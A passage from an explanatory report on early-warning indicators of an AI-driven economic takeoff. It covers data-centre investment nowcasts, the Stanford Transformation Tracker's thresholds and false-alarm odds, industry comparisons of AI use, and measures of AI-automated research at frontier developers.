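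The monthly construction figures can mislead in another way. In the data that Soto and colleagues assembled in July 2026, data-centre construction rose only from $56.2 billion in January to $59.3 billion in May, at annual rates. They suggested that a meaningful slowdown could mean that companies had built enough or expected lower returns. Peck (2026) reported in *Data center boom stays red-hot* that the figure had reached $105.2 billion by October, 94 percent higher than a year earlier. Revisions to earlier months may explain part of the jump, but an official who concluded from the slow spring growth that the boom was ending would have been wrong.

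The same official would have missed the surge by watching total construction spending, which fell by 1.9 percent in September, with a margin of error of 0.7 points, because home building fell sharply.

### Estimating investment from construction plans

Companies plan a data centre well before they spend most of the money. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses those plans to estimate recent or current investment before the official figure is out, which is called nowcasting.

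They first needed an official figure to compare it with. BEA has no line for total data-centre investment, so they calculated one:

data-centre investment = data-centre construction + (computer investment − its 2015–2022 trend).

Computer investment was $325 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. A straight line fitted to 2015–2022 gives about $181 billion for that quarter, so investment was $144 billion above the trend. Adding $54 billion of construction brings the total to about $199 billion, calculated from unrounded figures. The method assumes that spending on office laptops and other ordinary computers has kept to its old trend. It leaves out data-centre software and servers that companies assemble themselves. Soto and colleagues warn that the trend will become a less reliable guide over time.

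Brandsaas and colleagues used records of data-centre plans from Dodge Construction Network, a data company. The Census Bureau draws its sample of construction projects from Dodge too, but Dodge's project values have the advantage that they apparently include equipment as well as buildings. New plans averaged about $7 billion a year in 2019–2022. They reached almost $300 billion in 2024 and more than $900 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

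Turning plans into spending takes three parameters, which they estimated from projects since 2003:

- Time to start: construction begins 11 months after a project enters planning, on average.
- Time to complete: a $1 billion project takes about 19 months to build, and larger ones take longer.
- Abandonment: about 33 percent of planned projects never start.

They then add up spending on every project under construction:

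investment in a month = sum over all projects under construction of (project cost ÷ months needed to build it).

A $1 billion project that enters planning in January would start in December and add about $53 million a month for 19 months. With a one-in-three chance of abandonment, its expected contribution is $35 million a month.

Brandsaas and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations. In each one, they varied the parameters slightly and assumed that a different random selection of planned projects would be abandoned. The results were close to the official measure in the quarters it covered. For later quarters, average simulated investment rose from an annual rate of $180 billion at the end of 2025 to $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026, with 90 percent of simulations between $240 billion and $450 billion.

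A few enormous projects cause much of that spread. The total drops noticeably in simulations where a project such as Stargate, a huge data-centre project led by OpenAI and its partners, is abandoned. The simulations treat each abandonment as independent, but a financial crisis or a loss of faith in AI could stop many projects at once, so the risk of a low outcome is probably greater than the range suggests. The abandonment rate has varied from about 20 to 45 percent a year, and a rate of 45 percent would lower average investment by 18 percent.

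Beyond about a year, the forecast depends on plans not yet made. If new plans arrived at a quarter of their 2024–2025 average pace, investment would be about $360 billion at the end of 2027. It would be about $610 billion if they arrived at that average pace, and about $930 billion at twice the pace. Even the lowest figure is about twice the level estimated for late 2025, because projects already planned would keep builders busy for a few years. A collapse in new plans could therefore give a government a year or more of notice before investment fell.

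### How the nowcast turned out

Official figures now exist for both quarters. The last column shows the results of the formula above on the data available in July 2026, using the same straight-line trend.

| Quarter | Nowcast, $ billion at annual rates | From official data, $ billion at annual rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q4 | 180 | 199 |
| 2026 Q2 | 370 | 280 |

The nowcast correctly predicted a large increase, and its range included the outcome. But it estimated that investment would double in six months, and the actual rise was about 40 percent. Investment had risen by about $87 billion in the year to the second quarter of 2025. A simpler method, which adds the same amount again, gives $214 billion for the second quarter of 2026, closer to the outcome than the nowcast's $370 billion. A second simple method, which assumes the same percentage growth, gives more than $400 billion, further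 from the outcome than the nowcast.

The timing assumptions may explain much of the error. Projects worth more than $250 million took an average of 15 months to start, but the simulations used 11 months for projects of every size. Brandsaas and colleagues found that the difference wasn't statistically significant, but most of the money is in large projects. They also spread each project's cost evenly over construction, whereas official statistics record servers when companies buy them. If the servers for a 20-month project arrive in month 15, the simulations count most of their cost too early.

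Construction surged soon afterwards, so delay is a more likely explanation than mass abandonment. Rainey also reports that computer investment grew quickly in the third quarter. The difference between delay and abandonment matters for an early warning because a delayed project, unlike an abandoned one, still adds to AI capital.

Construction plans will probably become less useful as the industry matures. A company may not need a construction project to replace old chips in an existing building, so the plans would miss more of the spending once most of it went to replacements.

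### Other fast sources

Governments could also use surveys, company reports and records of AI use. Each has its own gaps and its own rules about who has to report.

| Source | Main gap | How it could mislead | Confidentiality | Who must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction plans | Software and replacement servers | Developers can announce projects they never build | Dodge controls access to its records | Nobody |
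| Census Bureau's business survey | How much AI each firm uses | Firms interpret "using AI" differently | Federal law protects individual answers | Nobody; answering is voluntary |
| Company reports | Privately held developers | Leasing reduces reported spending | Public | Listed companies |
| Proposed token index | Models that firms run themselves | Providers can change how they count | Few providers, so detailed figures could expose them | Nobody, under the present proposal |

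The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In the data from Soto and colleagues, the share answering yes rose from 30 percent in late December 2025 to 38 percent in mid-June 2026 among firms with at least 250 employees, and from 17 to 20 percent among firms with one to four employees. These figures average four consecutive surveys to reduce noise, which makes the information about three weeks older.

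The survey would be good at showing AI spreading to new firms but poor at showing a takeoff among existing users. A bank would answer yes whether it used one chatbot or 10,000 AI agents. Counting firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a large employer. Brookings cites an earlier Census survey in which fewer than 6 percent of firms used AI in 2018, but the share was 18 percent when weighted by employment. Firms have little reason to lie in an anonymous survey, though that could change if their answers affected taxes or regulation. Congress could make answering compulsory, as it has for the economic census every five years, but this would mean more paperwork for small businesses.

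The business survey is one item on a list of public indicators that Soto and colleagues published in July 2026. They group the indicators in the order in which they expect a new technology to affect the economy:

- Capabilities and costs, such as the price of chips and the length of tasks that models can complete.
- Investment and adoption, including construction, computer investment, company spending and the business survey.
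- Productivity and labour, such as productivity by industry, youth unemployment, layoffs and job openings.

The list is most useful for comparing series. For example, South Korea's export price index for memory chips rose by 21 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. South Korean firms supply about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the most common kind of memory, so a rise in spending on servers during those months may partly reflect higher component prices. Soto and colleagues also suggest that if company spending rises while construction levels off, this could indicate a shortage of supplies or a shift towards software.

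Company spending is the strongest of the fast investment sources on the list because companies must report it by law. The largest listed companies must file quarterly accounts within 40 days and annual accounts within 60, and can face penalties for false figures. Six companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave, bought $156 billion of property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, up from $79 billion a year earlier.

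None of these sources measures how much work AI is doing. Brookings proposes a "Generative AI Intensity Index" based on the tokens that models process. AI providers already count tokens to bill customers. Under the proposal, they would convert the counts into a common unit, group them by customers' industry and region, remove identifying details and send the totals to the government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, could set rules for counting and privacy.

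Such an index could be very fast because the counting is automatic, and it would measure how intensively AI is used, not just whether it is used. The choice of unit is a problem. Korinek and McKelvey estimated that models were using 2.2 times as many tokens each year to answer the same benchmark questions. If total tokens tripled in a year, the number of questions answered would then have risen by only 36 percent. A provider could also raise its count to attract investors, or lower it to avoid regulation, by changing how its software splits text into tokens. Auditors could check the counts against revenue and electricity use.

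The index would miss businesses that run open-weight models on their own servers. It would also miss an AI developer using thousands of agents to improve its next model, unless the rules covered providers' own use. Such use may be among the earliest signs of a takeoff. The index may also assign use through resellers to the wrong industry. If a law firm uses a legal program built on another company's model, the model's provider may record the use under software, because its customer is the company that sells the program.

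Because there are so few large providers, confidentiality rules would limit how finely the government could break down the published index, just as they leave gaps in other official tables.

Brookings envisages a partnership with the major providers, so any of them could refuse to join or could withdraw later. If a provider with 40 percent of the market withdrew, measured AI use would fall by 40 percent even if the economy had not changed. Compulsory reporting would prevent that, but probably only for providers subject to American law.

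### Shutdowns and budgets

Official figures depend on agencies having money and staff. The US federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, halting most work at BEA, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. BEA's first figure for computer investment in the fourth quarter of 2025 came out on 20 February 2026, 51 days after the quarter ended instead of the usual 30 or so. Until then, the latest official figure was for the third quarter, an annual rate of $281 billion. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 was $384 billion, 37 percent higher.

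Delays at one agency spread to others that use its data. The Federal Reserve's *Private Domestic Sectors; Gross Fixed Investment, Nonresidential Structures, Transactions* (2026) gives investment for the third quarter of 2025 in an update dated 9 January 2026, 101 days after the quarter ended. The Federal Reserve, which stays open during shutdowns, normally publishes after about ten weeks. The shutdown is the obvious explanation for both delays.

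Some data can't be collected later. BEA could calculate late investment figures from company records, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics never published an unemployment rate for October 2025 because nobody conducted the household survey that month.

Tight budgets damage official statistics more slowly. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting consumer prices in Buffalo, Lincoln and Provo because it lacked the resources. Re-estimating AI deflators every quarter, or surveying who controls the country's servers, would need some of the same kinds of staff.

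Private sources can fill a short gap in official statistics. Listed companies kept reporting during the 2025 shutdown, and a token index could in principle keep running too. But Brandsaas and colleagues could test their nowcast only because BEA and the Census Bureau eventually published official figures. A government that relied on private data for longer would have no official figures to check it against.

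## Telling a turning point from an investment boom

Even if the figures are prompt and accurate, three years of fast-rising investment could be the start of a takeoff, the upswing of an ordinary business cycle, a bubble, or the continuation of a trend that began decades ago. A government needs a rule for how high a reading must be before it acts. Setting a lower threshold allows it to act sooner but increases the risk of false alarms.

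### What a stricter threshold costs

Suppose productivity growth normally averages 1.5 percent a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of year-to-year variation) of one percentage point. In normal times, growth will exceed about 2.3 percent in one year out of five and about 3.1 percent in one year out of 20. Now suppose a takeoff raises average growth by another half point each year. The average passes 2.3 percent in the second year but doesn't pass 3.1 percent until the fourth. The stricter threshold gives a quarter as many false alarms but delays the warning by two years.

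Several high readings in a row are weaker evidence of a turning point than they may seem, because high years in economic data tend to follow one another. A year in the top fifth would be followed by another 20 percent of the time if each year were independent of the last, but almost two-thirds of the time if four-fifths of each year's deviation from the average carried over into the next. A good test has to allow for how long ordinary ups and downs last.

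### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of AI indicators in June, including a tracker that applies such a test to 12 US series every month. The lab first called it the Takeoff Tracker and later renamed it the Transformation Tracker.

The tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's six tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It drops the elasticity of substitution because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain, and it drops the capital-to-output ratio because a takeoff could move it either way. It also drops productivity growth that the standard accounts miss, since nobody regularly publishes estimates of it, though the lab hopes to add a measure later.

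The table shows how Stanford Digital Economy Lab classified each series on 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | Evidence of takeoff | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | Elevated |
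| Capital share of income | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly down |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share in any industry | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of all equipment | Mild | Back to its level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
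| Software and R&D as a share of private non-residential assets | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

That makes six neutral, four mild and two strong. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) gives the May count as seven, three and two. Only the real interest rate changed category, from neutral to mild. Both versions describe interest rates as "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution", so the rate probably moved only slightly, across a threshold. The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation in either month.

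The network-adjusted capital share is the part of each dollar spent on a product that becomes capital income anywhere in the supply chain. Suppose a company sells a server for $1,000. It pays $300 in wages, keeps $100 as capital income and spends $600 on chips. Its own capital share is $100 ÷ ($300 + $100) = 25 percent, which suggests that making servers takes a lot of human work. But if 80 percent of the chip spending, or $480, eventually becomes capital income, the network-adjusted share is ($100 + $480) ÷ $1,000 = 58 percent.

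A share of 100 percent would mean that machines could make more machines without human labour. This measure comes closer than any other in the tracker to directly testing the theory behind takeoff. Both versions of it were neutral in July.

An ordinary investment boom could explain most of the six indicators that weren't neutral. Building data centres raises the share of information-processing equipment and electricity demand. Software spending raises both software measures. Heavy borrowing can raise real interest rates. The capital share was rising long before the AI boom.

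### How the tracker sets its thresholds

The lab first converts each share into a logit, the logarithm of share ÷ (1 − share). A share of 50 percent becomes 0 and one of 90 percent becomes about 2.2. Unlike a percentage, a logit has no upper or lower limit, so a simulation can't produce an impossible share such as 105 percent. The lab then takes four steps:

1. Fit a straight-line trend to data from the start of the series, usually 1997, to 2019. The model lets each deviation from the trend depend on earlier ones, which allows for the persistence of booms and slumps.
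2. Use the fitted model to generate many artificial histories, and fit the model again to each one. The results differ because a short series gives only a rough idea of the true trend.
3. Simulate the years after 2019 from each refitted model, with the trend held flat at its 2010 level.
4. Compare the latest one-year average of the real data with the one-year averages in the simulations.

A reading at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. A reading at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral. Averaging over a year reduces noise, but a sudden jump then takes up to a year to affect the reading fully.

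Ending the sample in 2019 keeps the AI boom out of the definition of normal. It also keeps out the pandemic, so the simulations may show too little variation.

Holding the trend flat from 2010 has a larger effect on the results. Suppose a share stood at 35 percent in 2010 and has risen by 0.3 percentage points every year since, reaching 39.5 percent in 2025. If the 95th percentile of the simulations is 38 percent, the indicator counts as strong evidence even though its growth has never changed. It would have reached that threshold in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. If the lab had extended the old trend to 2025, the expected value would also be 39.5 percent and the reading would be neutral.

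The lab chose this deliberately, because it counts the persistence of an old trend as evidence. That is defensible, since the capital share in Nordhaus's model climbs for decades before growth becomes explosive. But both strong readings in the tracker are for series that the lab describes as continuing a historical upward trend. They show that the economy is still moving in the direction theory predicts for a takeoff, but they don't show that anything has changed recently.

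Holding the trend flat makes the test harder to pass for a series that was falling before 2019. Information-processing equipment, for example, lost share from 2000 to 2015. If the lab extended that decline, the share could count as evidence just by levelling off. With a flat trend, it has to rise above its 2010 level. An early-warning system could publish both versions, using the flat trend to show how far an indicator has moved since 2010 and the extended trend to show whether it has departed from its old path.

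### How many indicators would be high by chance

In normal times, each indicator has a 20 percent chance of reaching the lower threshold and a 5 percent chance of reaching the higher one. With 12 indicators, an average of 12 × 0.20 = 2.4 would reach the lower threshold by chance, including 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 that would also reach the higher one. In July, six indicators reached the lower threshold, and two of those also reached the higher one.

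If the indicators were independent, six or more would exceed the lower threshold by chance about 2 percent of the time. The corresponding probability for May, when five did, was about 7 percent. One more indicator crossing the threshold therefore made the result look less than a third as likely.

The indicators aren't independent, however. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, so faster output growth usually raises it too. Total factor productivity growth is a component of labour productivity growth. Two of the capital measures include software, and a cold winter can raise both energy measures.

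Suppose, for example, that the 12 indicators form four independent groups of three, and the three in each group always move together. The expected number above the lower threshold is still 2.4, but the probability of six or more being above it rises from 2 percent to about 18 percent, because this happens whenever at least two of the four groups are above the threshold.

Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm further. A government might check once a year and act when six or more indicators are high. If each year's check were independent of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 18 percent with independent indicators and about 86 percent with the four groups.

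All these calculations assume that the economy was flat after 2010, apart from ordinary fluctuations. Of the ten indicators left after excluding the two with long upward trends, four were above the lower threshold in July. Chance would produce at least that many about 12 percent of the time even if all ten were independent, so the July count isn't strong evidence of a turning point.

A better calculation would simulate all 12 series together, preserving the links between them, and count how often six or more were high at once. Counting each series equally also gives a slight rise in electricity generation as much weight as a productivity boom. More data centres would be enough to raise electricity generation, while a productivity boom would be much closer to what a takeoff means.

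### Would the computer boom have raised a false alarm?

The computer boom of the 1990s is an obvious test case for these signals. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) recounts that economists took about 13 years to agree that information technology had contributed significantly to growth. They concluded that making and investing in it had accounted for over a quarter of US growth in the mid-1990s and early 2000s, but found little evidence that it had made the industries using it more productive, beyond the effect of the equipment itself.

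Part of the delay came from waiting for more data, but the accounts were also changing. BEA introduced chain-type indexes in January 1996. The older method valued each year's output at the prices of a fixed base year, which gave too much weight to computers as their prices fell.

Suppose an economy produces $10 billion of computers and $990 billion of other goods, at current prices. Computers cost ten times as much in the base year, so the old method counts them as $100 billion. The next year, the quantity of computers grows by 50 percent and the quantity of other goods by 2 percent. Growth is 6.4 percent at base-year prices but only about 2.5 percent at recent prices. A chain-type index updates the prices every year, so it gives a figure close to 2.5 percent. A government using the old method could have mistaken a computer boom for a takeoff only because the base year was out of date.

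In 1999 BEA began counting software as investment, which could raise measured growth. Suppose GDP without business software grows 3 percent, from 1,000 to 1,030, while companies' software spending rises from 15 to 18. Counting that spending as investment makes GDP 1,015 in the first year and 1,048 in the second, so growth rises to about 3.25 percent. In the late 1990s the Bureau of Labor Statistics also used hedonic prices more for information technology and added a measure of the services that this capital provides.

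A backtest on today's revised data doesn't show what an official would have seen at the time. In 2000 nobody could have calculated the tracker's share for software and R&D from the official capital stock, because R&D didn't count as an asset until 2013. A fair test would need the figures BEA published each year. Even then, an analyst couldn't simply rerun the tracker's model for 2000, because most of its series start in 1997.

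A rough backtest is still possible for some of the main signals. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts output growth at about 5 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, compared with a norm of 3 percent.

| Signal | Around 2000 | Would it have suggested a takeoff? |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | About 5 percent a year, up from 3 | Yes |
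| Labour productivity growth | Up from about 1.5 percent a year in 1987–1995 | Yes |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of all equipment | High, shortly before a 15-year decline | Possibly, depending on the starting year |
| Capital share | No dramatic rise; labour's share of income was less than two points below its 1970 peak | Probably not |
| Productivity gains outside the technology industries | Little evidence of them | No |

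The more that deviations in growth persist from one year to the next, the weaker the output signal would have looked. Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of two points. If years are independent, a five-year average two points above normal is at about the 99th percentile. If half of each year's deviation carries over into the next, it is at about the 93rd. Under the tracker's thresholds, the same boom would count as strong evidence in the first case and mild evidence in the second.

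An alarm based on output and productivity would therefore probably have gone off falsely in 2000. The technology had raised growth, but growth did not keep accelerating. Output growth that rises from 3 to 5 percent and stays there for a few years could come from a successful but ordinary technology, whereas in a takeoff it would keep rising.

The signals in July 2026 were almost the reverse. The capital share counted as strong evidence, while output and productivity growth were neutral. A government that required both a high capital share and accelerating growth, including outside the technology industries, before raising an alarm would probably have avoided a false alarm in 2000 and would have raised none in July 2026. It would also have to wait longer to raise a true alarm, because productivity growth is likely to be among the last signs.

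In the 1990s, companies that wanted to use computers generally had to buy them. BEA's *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact* notes that adopting AI doesn't always require a large capital investment. An industry's investment is therefore a poorer guide to whether it uses AI than it was to whether it used computers.

### Productivity growth from fewer hours

Labour productivity has been growing faster even though the tracker classes it as neutral. According to CSIS, it grew about 1.3 percent a year in 2013–2019 and 2.4 percent a year since 2022. The question is whether businesses are producing more or merely using fewer hours of work:

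labour productivity growth = output growth − growth in hours worked.

If output grows by 3 percent and hours by 1.5 percent, productivity grows by 1.5 percent. If growth in hours then falls to 0.5 percent, productivity growth rises to 2.5 percent even though output grows no faster.

CSIS finds a pattern much like this. Output growth barely changed from its 2013–2019 pace, while growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 points a year. In the 1990s boom, by contrast, output accelerated from the first year. CSIS therefore compares recent productivity growth to the recovery after the 2009 financial crisis, when labour input fell faster than output.

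Its explanation is that companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and have since let their workforces shrink. Growth in hours worked also fell most after 2022 in the industries that had kept the most surplus labour. If that is the cause, the faster productivity growth will end once the surplus is gone.

Fewer hours could also be a sign that AI is replacing workers. But Carollo and colleagues find that most of the rise in productivity growth came before the current AI innovations, which is evidence against AI as the main cause. Another check is the San Francisco Federal Reserve's measure of total factor productivity, which removes the effect of using existing workers and equipment more intensively. It grew by just 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent.

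Misreading the cause of the recent acceleration could be expensive. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, assumed for the first time that AI would raise output per worker. CSIS calculates that federal borrowing over ten years could be about $2.2 trillion higher than expected if the labour-driven part of the acceleration disappears.

### Comparing industries that use more and less AI

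National totals combine the effects of AI with those of everything else in the economy. Comparing industries can help, because a recession or a change in interest rates affects many of them at once. Soto and colleagues suggest that a widening gap in productivity growth between industries more and less exposed to AI could be a sign of broader change. They found faster growth in the more exposed industries, but the trends had been fairly consistent over time.

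Highfill and Samuels tested for such a change in BEA's industry data. They used Census surveys to rank 19 private sectors by the proportion of businesses using AI, and called the top quarter "AI-intensive". Businesses that were only testing AI counted as using it. In 2022 the AI-intensive group consisted of information, real estate and leasing, professional services, company management and education. The 19 sectors contain 61 industries, 11 of which are in the AI-intensive group.

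They then compared each group's growth in 2022–2023 with its growth before 2022:

estimated effect = change in AI-intensive industries − change in other industries.

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. In a second paper, published in April 2026, Highfill and Samuels applied it to costs and prices. The table shows average annual growth, with effects in percentage points. The last column defines the groups by AI use in 2018 but keeps 2022 as the year when effects could begin.

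| Growth, % a year | AI-intensive, before 2022 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Others, before 2022 | Others, 2022–23 | Estimated effect | Effect with 2018 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 |
| Labour productivity | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Output prices | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 |

The estimated effect on total factor productivity is large and statistically significant, but about 40 percent of it comes from a decline in the other industries. For labour productivity, that share is about 94 percent. AI-intensive industries were improving at almost the same rate as before, while growth in the other industries had stopped.

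The price result has the same weakness. Prices in AI-intensive industries rose faster in 2022–2023 than before, but they count as having fallen relative to other prices because inflation rose much more in other industries. If post-pandemic inflation raised prices more for goods producers than for universities and law firms, the method would wrongly attribute the difference to AI.

Defining AI-intensive sectors as the top quarter in 2018 instead of 2022 more than halves both productivity estimates, and neither is then statistically significant. The two groups differ by only one sector, with education replacing finance in 2022. An early warning shouldn't depend on which of these two sectors counts as AI-intensive.

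The evidence that AI-intensive industries used less labour holds up better. Labour's contribution to their output growth fell by 0.8 percentage points a year relative to other industries under the 2022 definition, and by 0.9 points under the 2018 one. Both estimates are statistically significant. AI replacing some work could explain this, but so could the release of surplus workers that CSIS describes.

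The shift in costs is the result closest to the capital share. Labour's share of the value of output fell by 1.1 percentage points a year in AI-intensive industries relative to the others, while capital's share rose by 0.8 points. Most of this shift came from changes within the AI-intensive industries, unlike the labour productivity result. Highfill and Samuels didn't publish the same estimates for the 2018 groups, so it isn't clear whether the result would hold under the change that weakened the productivity findings. They found a significant effect only on how each share changed from year to year, not on its average level.

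After 2021, the contribution of computers and other IT hardware to growth in AI-intensive industries fell relative to other industries, which is puzzling for anyone using investment to track AI. The contribution of purchased services fell too, so a switch to renting computing from the cloud does not seem to explain the result. Highfill and Samuels suggest that AI may let companies economise on inputs of every kind.

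CSIS, by contrast, found that none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries' productivity accelerated through 2024 or in which industries growth in hours worked slowed after 2022. One of the measures was based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. The finding doesn't rule out gains at individual companies, but CSIS argues that it does rule out effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024.

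Evidence about young workers also depends on how researchers group the data. In the 2022 grouping, Highfill and Samuels found that AI-intensive industries shifted towards workers under 25 relative to those aged 25 to 44. But in payroll records from the company ADP, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had shrunk by 3.8 percent a year since ChatGPT's release in the most AI-exposed occupations, while growing by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. Both findings can be true, because an industry can hire more young people overall while hiring fewer young programmers, and because the payroll data run to April 2026, whereas the BEA data end in 2023.

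Highfill and Samuels call their results preliminary. They weighted industries equally regardless of size and did not test other starting years for AI's effects. The underlying surveys are also hard to compare because the definition of AI and the answer options changed. In 2022, 5.2 percent of businesses said they used AI, and 24.6 percent said they didn't know, up from 6.7 percent in 2018. Highfill and Samuels recommend asking the same questions every year and publishing the answers for more narrowly defined industries.

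## AI progress that investment figures do not record

A takeoff could begin inside an AI developer that buys hardly any new chips. Better algorithms let the same chips train a more capable model, which can then help researchers find the next improvement. Investment, output and productivity could all look normal while AI progress was already accelerating.

### How a takeoff could start with the same chips

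Suppose a developer has enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers. They find a method that halves the computing each of them needs, so the same chips can now run 20,000. The larger group works faster, but the easiest discoveries are behind it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that in many models the outcome depends on one number:

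*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs.

If *r* is above one, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, even with a fixed stock of hardware. If it is below one, progress slows.

Estimates of *r* may be too high, because some algorithms work better in larger training runs. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a developer triples its training compute in a year and finds that its new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. With the old amount of compute, they would have been only 2.5 times as efficient. Correcting for this difference would lower an estimated *r* of 1.2 to about 0.9, below the threshold. Davidson guesses that the real correction is small, but developers haven't published the data needed to check.

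### How the accounts record AI that does AI research

Statisticians value a developer's internal use of AI for research at cost, as they do other assets that companies make for themselves. They count it only if the company reports that cost as research or software development. Korinek and McKelvey note that their framework matches the national accounts on nominal research spending but differs on how to treat the productivity gains from computing used in research.

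In a hypothetical example, a developer replaces half its research staff with AI and makes ten times as many useful discoveries on the same budget.

| $ million, except discoveries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 600 | 300 |
| Computing for experiments | 300 | 300 |
| Computing to run AI researchers | 100 | 400 |
| Total research budget | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Useful discoveries | 10 | 100 |
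| Recorded investment if all costs count as research | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded investment if the company books its AI researchers as a running expense | 900 | 600 |
| Recorded investment if statisticians estimate it from staff pay, with an unchanged cost factor | 1,000 | 500 |

Recorded investment stays flat under the most favorable treatment and falls by a third or a half under the other two, even though this is the most productive year in the company's history. Correcting for prices doesn't help if the price index for research follows the cost of staff and computing.

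If a developer keeps a better model for its own research instead of selling it, the gain might not appear in the national accounts for a long time. A developer can also move chips it already has from serving customers to running AI researchers, which adds nothing to the capital stock.

Two figures from inside the company would show the change. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking how developers divide their computing between uses, and the capital share of their research spending:

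capital share of AI research = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending.

In the example, this share rises from 40 to 70 percent. Companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes, so the share should be easy to calculate. But it also rises when chips get more expensive or a company starts a larger training run. An increase in computing for internal use of AI relative to customer use would be more specific evidence of automated research.

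### How much progress comes from algorithms

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separate the effects of algorithms and computing with a simple equation:

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + algorithmic quality.

They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation used one training recipe. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms alone would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total. With *k* at 0.168, a gain of 0.3 units means that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

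The sixfold figure is very uncertain because *k* is based on only 12 models. The estimate is fourfold or fivefold using the first two generations of Llama and twentyfold using the third. The full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. Carollo and colleagues cite a separate estimate of about threefold.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* points out that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

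Such a training run is small compared with total investment. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, or about 0.02 percent of what Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were set to spend on capital in 2026. The experiments leading up to the run would cost more, but even several times that amount would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary quarterly variation in computer investment.

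### What developers disclose about their own research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

A small increase in AI's share of research work can produce a large increase in research speed. Suppose research tasks must be done in sequence, and AI finishes its share instantly while people do the rest at their usual pace. If AI does 26 percent of the work, research goes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last task that depends on people could accelerate progress dramatically while barely changing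 the measures of automation.

From August to October 2026, the evaluation group METR tried to measure the speed of AI progress at Anthropic by examining internal data and unreleased models and interviewing staff. According to Globaia's summary of the results, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up in October to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. AI was mainly helping researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

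Outsiders can't fully check this progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

OpenAI has published evidence on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Larger training runs can lower the loss too, so the acceleration isn't proof of better algorithms.

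The measure can also miss progress entirely. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. Most of the improvement between them came from later stages of training, which the loss doesn't reflect.

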